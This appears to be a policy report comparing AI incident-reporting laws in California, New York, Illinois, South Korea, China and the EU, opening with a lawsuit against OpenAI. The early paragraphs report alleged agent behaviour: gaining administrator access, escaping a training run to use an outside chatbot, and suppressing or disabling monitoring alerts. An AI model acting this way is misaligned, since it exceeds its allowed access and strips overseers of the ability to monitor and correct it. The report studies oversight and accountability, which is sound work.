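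Bonta describes several incidents. He alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He also alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

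Bonta also wrote that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this in practice, it would come close to the deceptive behaviour that SB 53 requires developers to report, but it would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nothing public shows whether Cal OES received a report about it.

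The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. If the claim about employees is true, OpenAI weakened one of the few checks on a company's decision not to report an incident.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems also broke into places they should not have.

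Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum SB 53 penalty for one unreported incident. The state may count violations differently, such as one for each misleading statement. The court-ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

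### Why the attorney general found out more

| | Cal OES | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Caroline Thomas Jacobs, who leads an office in the governor's administration | Rob Bonta, who holds an elected post |
| Power to demand information from OpenAI | None under SB 53 | Investigative subpoena |
| Main public steps | Testimony on 10 August and a press statement in September | Investigation announced in September, lawsuit filed in November |
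| What the public learned | The office's view that the attack fell below the threshold | The count of more than 80 losses of control and allegations about other incidents |

Bonta's independence from the governor may explain this difference. Newsom, who signed SB 53, cannot dismiss the attorney general. Jacobs is also the governor's homeland security adviser, and if her staff had called SB 53 inadequate in August, they would have been criticising a law that the governor's office was still defending a month later. But there is no evidence that Newsom told Cal OES to say little. Mission Local reports that state officials acknowledged the limits of California's AI rules at the August hearing, and on 18 September Newsom himself ordered proposals for wider reporting.

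The difference in legal powers explains more than the difference in independence. Even if Cal OES had been fully independent of the governor in July, SB 53 would not have clearly required OpenAI to report the attack, and Cal OES would have had no right to question the company. The attorney general did not need an incident report to start an investigation, because the attack was already public and his authority came from general consumer and nuisance law. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave him the figure of more than 80 before the October subpoena or in response to it, but either way the company was dealing with an office that could compel answers and take it to court.

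Because of the reporting threshold, OpenAI could lawfully have told Cal OES nothing, and the same would have been true of any other receiving office. If legislators had kept the attorney general as the recipient but still adopted the narrower definition, OpenAI could have made the same argument for not reporting to him, though he would have kept his other powers. The case is therefore weak evidence for the claim that a closed reporting channel is only as useful as its recipient is independent, since it's doubtful that Cal OES ever received any report.

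Bonta may also have had political reasons to act. He was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him to revisit that deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). A lawsuit could help answer those critics, and an elected official can benefit from a prominent case against an unpopular company. But he filed the suit after the November election, and the pressure on OpenAI did not come only from California politics. Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition demanding transparency from the company after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

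The lawsuit may make other companies less willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI published a good deal about the attack, and Bonta used those disclosures in suing the company. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. But OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had apparently left out most of its losses of control, and the public learned the larger number only because an office with the power to punish had asked for it.

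### Proposals to change the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and it proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

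This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover an agent that escaped its sandbox without harming another organisation. OpenAI's request concerned monitoring more than reporting, and it did not propose a new receiving office or public access to reports.

Reporters disagree about how much OpenAI changed its position by asking for more regulation. The Next Web describes SB 53 as a law the company once fought. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, which warned about the cost of fragmented regulation, never mentioned SB 53 by name. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that the new rules could protect OpenAI's lead because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. Nathan Calvin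 of Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

Newsom's order of 18 September directed the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, the agencies were to propose how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including attacks like those of the summer. The order also covered outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous systems. Cal OES, which receives the reports, therefore helped decide how the system should change, and it had little reason to recommend giving its role to another office.

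The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. The Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing of AI models and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

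The changes listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would require companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

Widening the reporting duty to cover losses of control that injure nobody would probably matter more than shortening the deadline. The deadline runs from the moment a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility only five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Under a 48-hour rule, the state might have received a private report a few days sooner. Under a wider duty, the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May might have led to a report about two months before the attack.

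Arnold and Llerena would also widen the duty to report, but they would give companies more time in many cases. They suggest that only the most severe incidents need an urgent report. For an event like the Hugging Face attack, a company could start with a simple notice and give a fuller account after containing the problem. This resembles the chain of reports that Sidhu and colleagues propose. Officials would also need power to investigate and to adjust the rules as they learned which events mattered. Arnold and Llerena argue that unless capable people read the reports, the state bears most of the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

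None of the recommendations in the Jefferson Public Radio article would add a new recipient for incident reports or give the public access to them. If legislators adopted the recommendations, Cal OES would receive many more reports, which might make its anonymised annual summary more informative. With dozens of incidents from several companies, the office could describe common causes without making each company easy to identify.

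Arnold and Llerena favour more openness than that. They accept that companies need confidentiality for their intellectual property, but they would let the government publish information where appropriate. They cite the Hugging Face attack, where academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies analysed the public facts within days and raised many of the questions officials would need to ask.

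The proposed shutdown power could affect the independence of the receiving office. If Cal OES held it, the office that reads a company's account of an accident could also order the company to switch off its model, and companies might write more guarded reports. The article attributes the power only to "state officials". Giving it to another office would avoid this problem, but Cal OES would then have to pass urgent reports to that office quickly.

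None of these changes to incident reporting had become law by 18 November. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators questioned AI executives at a committee hearing in October. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would move quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener will not write the bill because he has won a seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce federal AI safety legislation.

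## New York, Illinois, South Korea and China: four other choices of office

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, but they chose different offices to receive the reports. New York's reports will go to a unit inside the state's financial regulator, and Illinois's will go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both duties begin on 1 January 2027. South Korea and China already have rules in force, but neither set resembles the American ones. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to report on their safety work to a ministry, while China requires reports of cybersecurity incidents, some of which may involve AI.

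### New York: a unit of the financial regulator

An early version of the RAISE Act would have sent incident reports to New York's attorney general and its homeland security and emergency services division, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

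That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces both original recipients of the reports with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. New York made much the same change as California, in that the attorney general no longer receives the reports but can still sue.

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), reports to the superintendent who runs the department. The governor nominates the superintendent and the state Senate votes on the nomination, as it did for Adrienne Harris in January 2022. When Harris left, Hochul appointed Kaitlin Asrow as acting superintendent (Araullo, *Kaitlin Asrow appointed acting superintendent*). The RAISE Act does not protect the superintendent or the head of DIGIT from dismissal, so DIGIT has little more independence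 from the governor than Cal OES does.

The large frontier developers that file reports with DIGIT also fund it. They must register, renew every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. This seems to pose little threat to DIGIT's independence, because the department sets the amounts and a large developer that doesn't pay isn't allowed to operate a frontier model in New York. The fees also give DIGIT money to hire people, which California's Department of Justice said it lacked when it was due to receive the reports there.

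#### A shorter deadline for the same events

New York uses SB 53's four categories and differs mainly in its deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery.

Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators wanted a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report threats that companies believed were imminent. The final act has the 72-hour deadline but covers only incidents that have already occurred, so it excludes most near misses.

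Suppose the water failure in the invented case had put a dialysis patient in hospital. On Monday the developer learns that its model escaped the operator's control and that the patient is ill, but its engineers have not confirmed that the escape caused the illness. In California, the developer could argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident, and that it will have 15 days to report one once it does. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period would probably start on Monday.

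The new wording would not have settled the argument over the Hugging Face attack, though, because that argument was mostly about what the definition covers, and New York uses the same definition.

New York also copies California's 24-hour notice for imminent dangers, and the notice does not have to go to DIGIT. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, smaller frontier developers must report but face no penalty under the act if they don't.

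#### What DIGIT can do with a report

The first report can be as short as California's. But DIGIT can write rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider requiring more information after an incident. It could require the later reports on cause and repair that Sidhu and colleagues propose. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

DIGIT's power to question a company is less clear. Each large developer must name three contacts, and the main contact is responsible for receiving the office's inquiries, but the act does not say that the company has to answer them.

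DIGIT may send reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can decide how much weight to give risks to trade secrets and security when it does so, whereas California's offices must "strongly consider" them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists expanded access to incident reports among New York's improvements on California's law, but only other officials gain access.

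The public cannot obtain the reports under New York's freedom of information law, even after DIGIT has passed them to another agency. The act also exempts assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but the exemption cites section 1421, while the duty to send summaries of these assessments is in section 1422. A court would probably treat the mismatch as a drafting error.

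From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. The report goes to the governor and to legislative leaders of both parties, so the governor's opponents will see at least this summary. DIGIT can also make rules about what companies publish. It might be able to require a developer to publish an account of an incident's cause while the original report stayed secret, which would make some incident information public without a new law.

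New York also closed a gap in California's law. If a developer follows an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state's, California might never receive its reports. New York has a similar option but requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of its federal report at the same time.

#### The people available to read the reports

DIGIT is a new office, and by November it had opened a registration portal for large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could add to DIGIT's technical expertise, but its announced work does not include incident reports.

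Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her staff will have to learn of incidents from DIGIT, the news or company employees. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an employee who wants to contradict the company's account has to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

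### Illinois: two recipients and an outside auditor

Illinois kept the attorney general as a recipient. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. The developer has 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The four categories of incident are the same as California's, and developers must again notify an appropriate authority of urgent dangers within 24 hours.

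The governor appoints the emergency agency's director with the Senate's consent, while voters elect the attorney general. Both offices must review every developer's report. If the agency ignored a report that embarrassed the governor, the attorney general could still act on it. The independence of either office therefore matters less, since a company would avoid scrutiny only if both overlooked the incident.

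The drawback is that a developer must send its report directly to the office that can sue it. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for failing to report an incident. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and the money goes into a fund connected with the attorney general's own cases. SB 315 also does not stop the attorney general from using a report in a case under another law. A company may therefore write a guarded report, but it has a strong reason to file one, because failing to report is itself a violation and the attorney general will know which reports have arrived.

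Employees can report to the same two offices. SB 315 protects safety staff who disclose dangers or violations to the emergency agency or the attorney general. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect other employees who disclose violations in good faith. The Illinois attorney general, unlike California's, should already have the company's report and could compare it with the employee's account.

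#### What the audit adds

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

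The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. The reporting duty is in a different section, so the audit does not directly check whether the company reported its incidents. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company must follow it. An auditor testing this could ask for the internal incident log and ask why the company decided that an event in it was not reportable.

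In Illinois, the developer would not have to report the water failure if nobody was hurt. But if the company had promised in its framework to carry out an internal investigation whenever a model escaped a user's control, and never did so, an auditor could record the missing investigation as a material deviation from the framework, even though neither receiving office had heard of the water failure.

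Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its website. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns permit. The two offices also receive the redacted copy. The auditor can examine everything reasonably needed for the audit, so a private firm hired by the developer may know more about an incident than either office.

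Illinois exempts the incident reports from its freedom of information law. The first annual summary of incidents is due by 1 January 2029, two years after the duty begins. Illinois does not have New York's rule on federal reports, so the state might not learn of incidents if a developer followed an approved federal standard. However, its condition for approval is stricter, since the federal standard must require independent audits of incident reporting. Illinois's own audit does not directly cover incident reporting.

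### South Korea: safety reports to a ministry

Few governments have gone as far as these states in setting up AI incident reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for measures such as reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

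South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing, and the government's decree sets the main threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure the American states use. The company responsible must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (information and communications technology).

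This duty is weaker than a duty to report each incident. Article 32 does not define a reportable event or set a deadline counted from when something goes wrong. If a model caused a death, the company's submission might describe it, but the article does not clearly require a separate notice. Wei and Heim include South Korea among the jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting, but whether it belongs there seems to depend on how broadly one reads this duty.

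The ministry lacks three of the four kinds of independence. The president appoints the minister. The act makes the ministry responsible for both developing the country's AI industry and supervising its safety. The ministry also both receives the submissions and has the power to investigate companies, order corrections and fine those that disobey. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. Still, it can question a company about something worrying in a submission, which SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to do.

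Article 32 does not provide for publication. A journalist could request a submission under South Korea's general disclosure law, but that law lets the ministry withhold business secrets. It is unclear whether any submission has described an actual incident.

### China: cybersecurity reports to the internet regulator

China's main reporting rule covers cybersecurity incidents in general, including those that involve AI. Since 1 November 2025, national measures have required anyone operating a network in China to report serious incidents, mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. An incident can result from an attack, a software flaw or an equipment failure, so an AI agent that broke into a company's systems could cause one.

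The measures grade incidents by severity, and operators must report those rated "relatively major" or worse. An incident can reach that level by causing direct losses of 5 million yuan, about $700,000. Most operators have four hours to notify the CAC's provincial office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, and they report to the authority for their sector and to the police. Operators must also submit a fuller account of the cause and the damage within 30 days of finishing their response.

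The financial threshold is far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and nobody has to be hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore be reportable in China if it cost enough. But the duty falls on whoever operates the affected network, so the victim would have to report the break-in, and it might not know whose AI was responsible or why the agents had attacked. The developer would have a clear duty only if the incident also harmed its own network.

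Many AI incidents would not count as cybersecurity incidents. For example, a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, or a model could deceive its developer during training, without damaging a network. China has separate rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, that require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it and report it to the authorities. This duty mainly helps the state control content and would miss most accidents.

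The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership, which chooses its head. The CAC writes many of China's AI rules and punishes companies that break them. The incident measures allow leniency for an operator that took reasonable precautions, reported properly and limited the damage, so companies have some reason to be candid with the CAC.

The measures do not provide for publishing individual reports, and it is unclear whether the CAC has released any count of those involving AI. China has no separately elected attorney general who could investigate outside the reporting system, as Bonta did in California. If the CAC mishandled a report, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

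### The United States federal government

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding federal channel for reporting AI incidents in general, although rules for particular products, such as automated cars, cover some of them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It therefore cannot oblige a company to report an incident to the government.

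A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the state channels. Two House members introduced it in July, and it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That restriction might have blocked the wider duty that California's agencies recommended in November. One of the sponsors has since outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws stand, but its full text is not public. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the current one passes it first.

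### The four offices compared

| | New York | Illinois | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Ministry of Science and ICT | CAC, usually through a provincial office |
| Who chooses the head | Governor nominates the superintendent, Senate confirms | Governor, with Senate consent (agency); voters (attorney general) | President | Communist Party leadership |
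| What companies report | SB 53's four categories of incident | SB 53's four categories of incident | Results of safety work on the largest models | Serious cybersecurity incidents, with or without AI |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | None for a single incident in Article 32 | 4 hours |
| Public access | Reports exempt; annual summary from 2028 | Reports exempt; redacted audits from 2028, annual summary by 2029 | No provision for publication | No provision for publication |
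| Duty begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 | 1 November 2025 |

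## European Union: reports on high-risk systems to national authorities

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This authority is the national body that checks products after they are on the market. Each member state chooses its own, so the EU will have at least 27 receiving offices. The duty probably doesn't apply to anyone until 2 December 2027, although many guides say it began in August 2026. Under a separate rule, companies report incidents with the largest general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office.

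### Which systems and harms the duty covers

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its use, not its computing power, so a small company may have to report. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, can also be high-risk. Cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery fall under their own safety laws instead.

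A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms below. The middle column gives examples from the European Commission's September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The time limits start when the company learns of the incident, and the company must report sooner if it can.

| Harm | How the draft guidance reads it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Includes deaths that follow from a doctor's reliance on a wrong AI result | 10 days |
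| Serious harm to health | A hospital stay, or temporary impairment of a body function | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Contaminated water, or a substation that takes years to replace | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Large-scale interference, such as recruitment software that excludes an ethnic group | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that no longer serves its purpose, with damage above 5% of its price | 15 days |

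The deadline for reporting a serious incident drops to two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", for example when one company's unlawful practice harms people in three member states at the same time.

These thresholds are far lower than California's. One patient's hospital stay can count, whereas SB 53's category for catastrophic harm requires mass casualties or enormous damage. But Article 73 requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses.

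The Act's reporting duty covers any breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, not only serious ones. The draft guidance would limit this to large-scale interference with those rights, so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. A company whose software refused one person a loan because of her ethnicity might then not have to report it, although one of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a single refused loan.

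The draft also removes most infrastructure failures from the Act's reporting requirement. The Act exempts companies from reporting most harms if another EU law already gives them an equivalent duty. The draft applies this exemption to AI systems for water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital infrastructure, so companies would only have to report these systems' breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. The two-day limit for reporting infrastructure failures would then rarely apply.

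In the hypothetical water failure, the AI company would have nothing to report under Article 73, even if the damage were permanent. The utility might have to report under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, which requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. But the utility may not know why the agent sent commands to the pumps. The draft seems to apply the exemption more broadly than Article 73 allows. The article exempts only AI companies that have an equivalent duty themselves, and NIS2 may apply to the utility but not to its AI supplier.

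### An invented case: a triage system that misranks patients

Suppose that in January 2028 a company begins selling software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act lists as high-risk. On the night of Sunday 5 March, the software gives a woman with sepsis a low rank. She waits five hours and dies. On Monday a doctor compares the ranking with her notes and suspects the software.

The hospital must immediately inform the company, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the company doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the hospital takes over the company's reporting duties. SB 53 puts no such duty on a developer's customers. In Europe, the authority should hear of the death even if the company decides it has nothing to report.

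The company learns of the death on Tuesday 7 March, so it must report by 17 March at the latest, and earlier if it already suspects a causal link. Under the wording in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the period might start a day earlier, when the hospital became aware. The company's lawyers might argue that a nurse should have noticed how ill the woman was, since the draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. But the draft also treats it as indirect harm when a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses an illness. The company files an incomplete report on 10 March, which Article 73 allows.

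The company must investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault without destroying evidence. A software update could correct the fault but make it impossible to reconstruct what went wrong. Article 73 requires the company to inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later study of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates, altered logs and overwritten training data. The company doesn't have to wait for permission, so it can save a copy of the old version, notify the authority and install the update the same day.

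The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, by 17 March, under the EU's general law on product surveillance. If the risk is serious, these can include a recall or a ban on sales, neither of which Cal OES could order. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

In late March the company's engineers discover that the software ranks patients lower if they described their symptoms through an interpreter. Hospitals in two other member states have the same problem. This could be unlawful discrimination and a widespread infringement, so the company has two days to report it to the authorities in all three states. Each authority must then tell the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission.

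On 28 April the company traces the fault to training data that contained few translated interviews, and completes its report. Article 73 sets no deadline for a complete report, so a slower company could leave the authority with an incomplete one for months unless the authority pressed for more.

The triage software might also count as a medical device. The company would then report the death under the EU's medical device rules, and Article 73 would cover only the discrimination. The office investigating the death might not know about the interpreters unless the member state had chosen one office to receive both reports.

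The recipient also changes if the same company or corporate group built both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. In most such cases, the AI Office now supervises the system and receives the incident report instead of a national authority, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If an Irish company's system harmed someone in Spain, this rule would require the AI Office to inform Ireland but not Spain.

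A company that fails to report may face a fine, but the amount can depend on the country. The Act caps fines for many breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the list of those breaches omits Article 73, so member states decide the penalty for failing to report. For systems under the AI Office, however, the 2026 amendments apply the same cap to every breach, including a failure to report.

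### Why the first reports are not due until December 2027

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, and the Future of Life Institute's page still lists that date. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remains 2 August 2026.

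The amending law postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX and is not on the list of postponed rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III and leaves other duties for high-risk systems in place. On a literal reading, Article 73 has therefore applied since August 2026.

Nobody seems to have anything to report under Article 73 yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that decides which systems are high-risk, Article 6, is among the postponed sections. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules begin to apply, unless the company later changes their design significantly. A system on sale today is therefore outside the whole scheme for now, including the reporting duty.

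The preamble to the amending law supports the reading that Article 73 is delayed. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission must write equivalent rules for machinery, including rules that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 so that they start at the same time as the rest of the high-risk rules. The amending law does not state the delay outright, so it remains an inference from several provisions.

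The exemption for older systems will continue after the delay ends. It covers a whole type and model, so if the triage company had sold its first copy in November 2027, hospitals could keep buying the same version in 2029 and Article 73 would not apply to its failures. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which might include public hospitals.

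The guidance also appears to still be a draft. The Act told the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). When the Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, it listed the guidance as still under preparation.

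The draft still lacks a promised explanation of how Article 73 fits with several other reporting laws, and some of its lists of examples end in blank brackets. Companies will not need the missing guidance until December 2027, but the Commission could still change the exemption for infrastructure or the limit on fundamental rights cases.

### Who can read the reports

Article 73 does not provide for publishing incident reports, although the Commission's draft lists transparency and public trust among the aims of reporting. Under Article 78, the Commission, the national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act must keep the information they obtain confidential and protect trade secrets, source code, inspections, investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings.

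This closes the channel in most cases, but less firmly than California's blanket exemption does. Article 78 requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so a journalist could still file a request, and the answer might differ between countries. She could also ask the Commission for what it holds. EU law lets the Commission refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

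The EU's general law on product surveillance also requires authorities to publish information relevant to protecting users, but each authority decides what is relevant. Under this law, an authority could warn hospitals about the triage software without publishing the company's report.

Other officials can check some of the market surveillance authority's work. The Commission receives notice of every serious incident reported to a national authority. A national body that protects fundamental rights can demand documents it needs for its own work. In the triage case, an equality commission could ask for the company's file and reach a different conclusion from the authority's.

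Under the 2026 amendments, however, the equality commission must send its request through the market surveillance authority. The authority must grant access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain the documents from the company. According to the preamble, such bodies keep any power other laws give them to approach a company directly. That power will matter if the authority is slow or has itself mishandled the case.

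### What "independent" means in the AI Act

Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires member states to give them enough money and permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It does not set a minimum term for an authority's head, limit the grounds for dismissal or expressly ban instructions from ministers.

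EU data protection law is stricter, requiring supervisors to act with "complete independence". The EU Court of Justice has explained in several cases what this involves.

In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court considered regional offices that checked how private companies used personal data. German state governments oversaw these offices. Germany argued that the offices only had to be independent of the companies they checked, and that government oversight kept them democratically accountable. The Court disagreed, holding that the mere risk of political influence breached the rule, because an office might adjust its decisions in advance to please the government. It added that a government might favour companies important to the local economy.

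The Court also answered the argument about democracy by noting that a parliament can still appoint an independent office's leaders, define its powers by law and require it to report on its work, and that courts can review its decisions. An office can therefore be accountable without taking orders from a minister or governor, which weakens the argument that AI incident reports should go to an executive office because voters can remove its political head.

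Austria had gone further than Germany by writing into law that members of its data protection commission took no instructions. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court held that this did not make the commission independent enough. The member who ran its daily work was a federal official with a superior, its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to be told about every aspect of its work.

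*Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned a data protection commissioner who lost his post when Hungary replaced his office with a new authority at the end of 2011, more than two years before his six-year term was due to end. The Court accepted that a country may reorganise its authorities, but held that Hungary should have let him finish his term. A head who can be removed early has a reason to obey the government even without an order.

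The AI Act does not generally set these tests, which Cal OES would clearly fail. Its wording closely follows the EU's general product surveillance law, under which a ministry can serve as the authority, and it leaves out the word "complete". But the Court said in the German case that independence for a public body normally means freedom from instructions and pressure, so a minister who told an authority to ignore the triage report would probably breach Article 70. It is much less certain that merely having the power to dismiss the authority's head would breach it. The Court does not appear to have ruled on the article yet.

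#### A stricter rule for police, migration and justice systems

The Act requires complete independence where the government is most likely to be the user. For high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum, border control, justice and democratic processes, Article 74 requires member states to choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Members of either body must have terms of at least four years, take no instructions, and lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify. The authority must not interfere with judges' decisions in court cases.

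For example, if face-recognition software repeatedly led police to arrest the wrong people, the interior ministry might not want a close investigation, and an authority under that ministry would be badly placed to conduct one.

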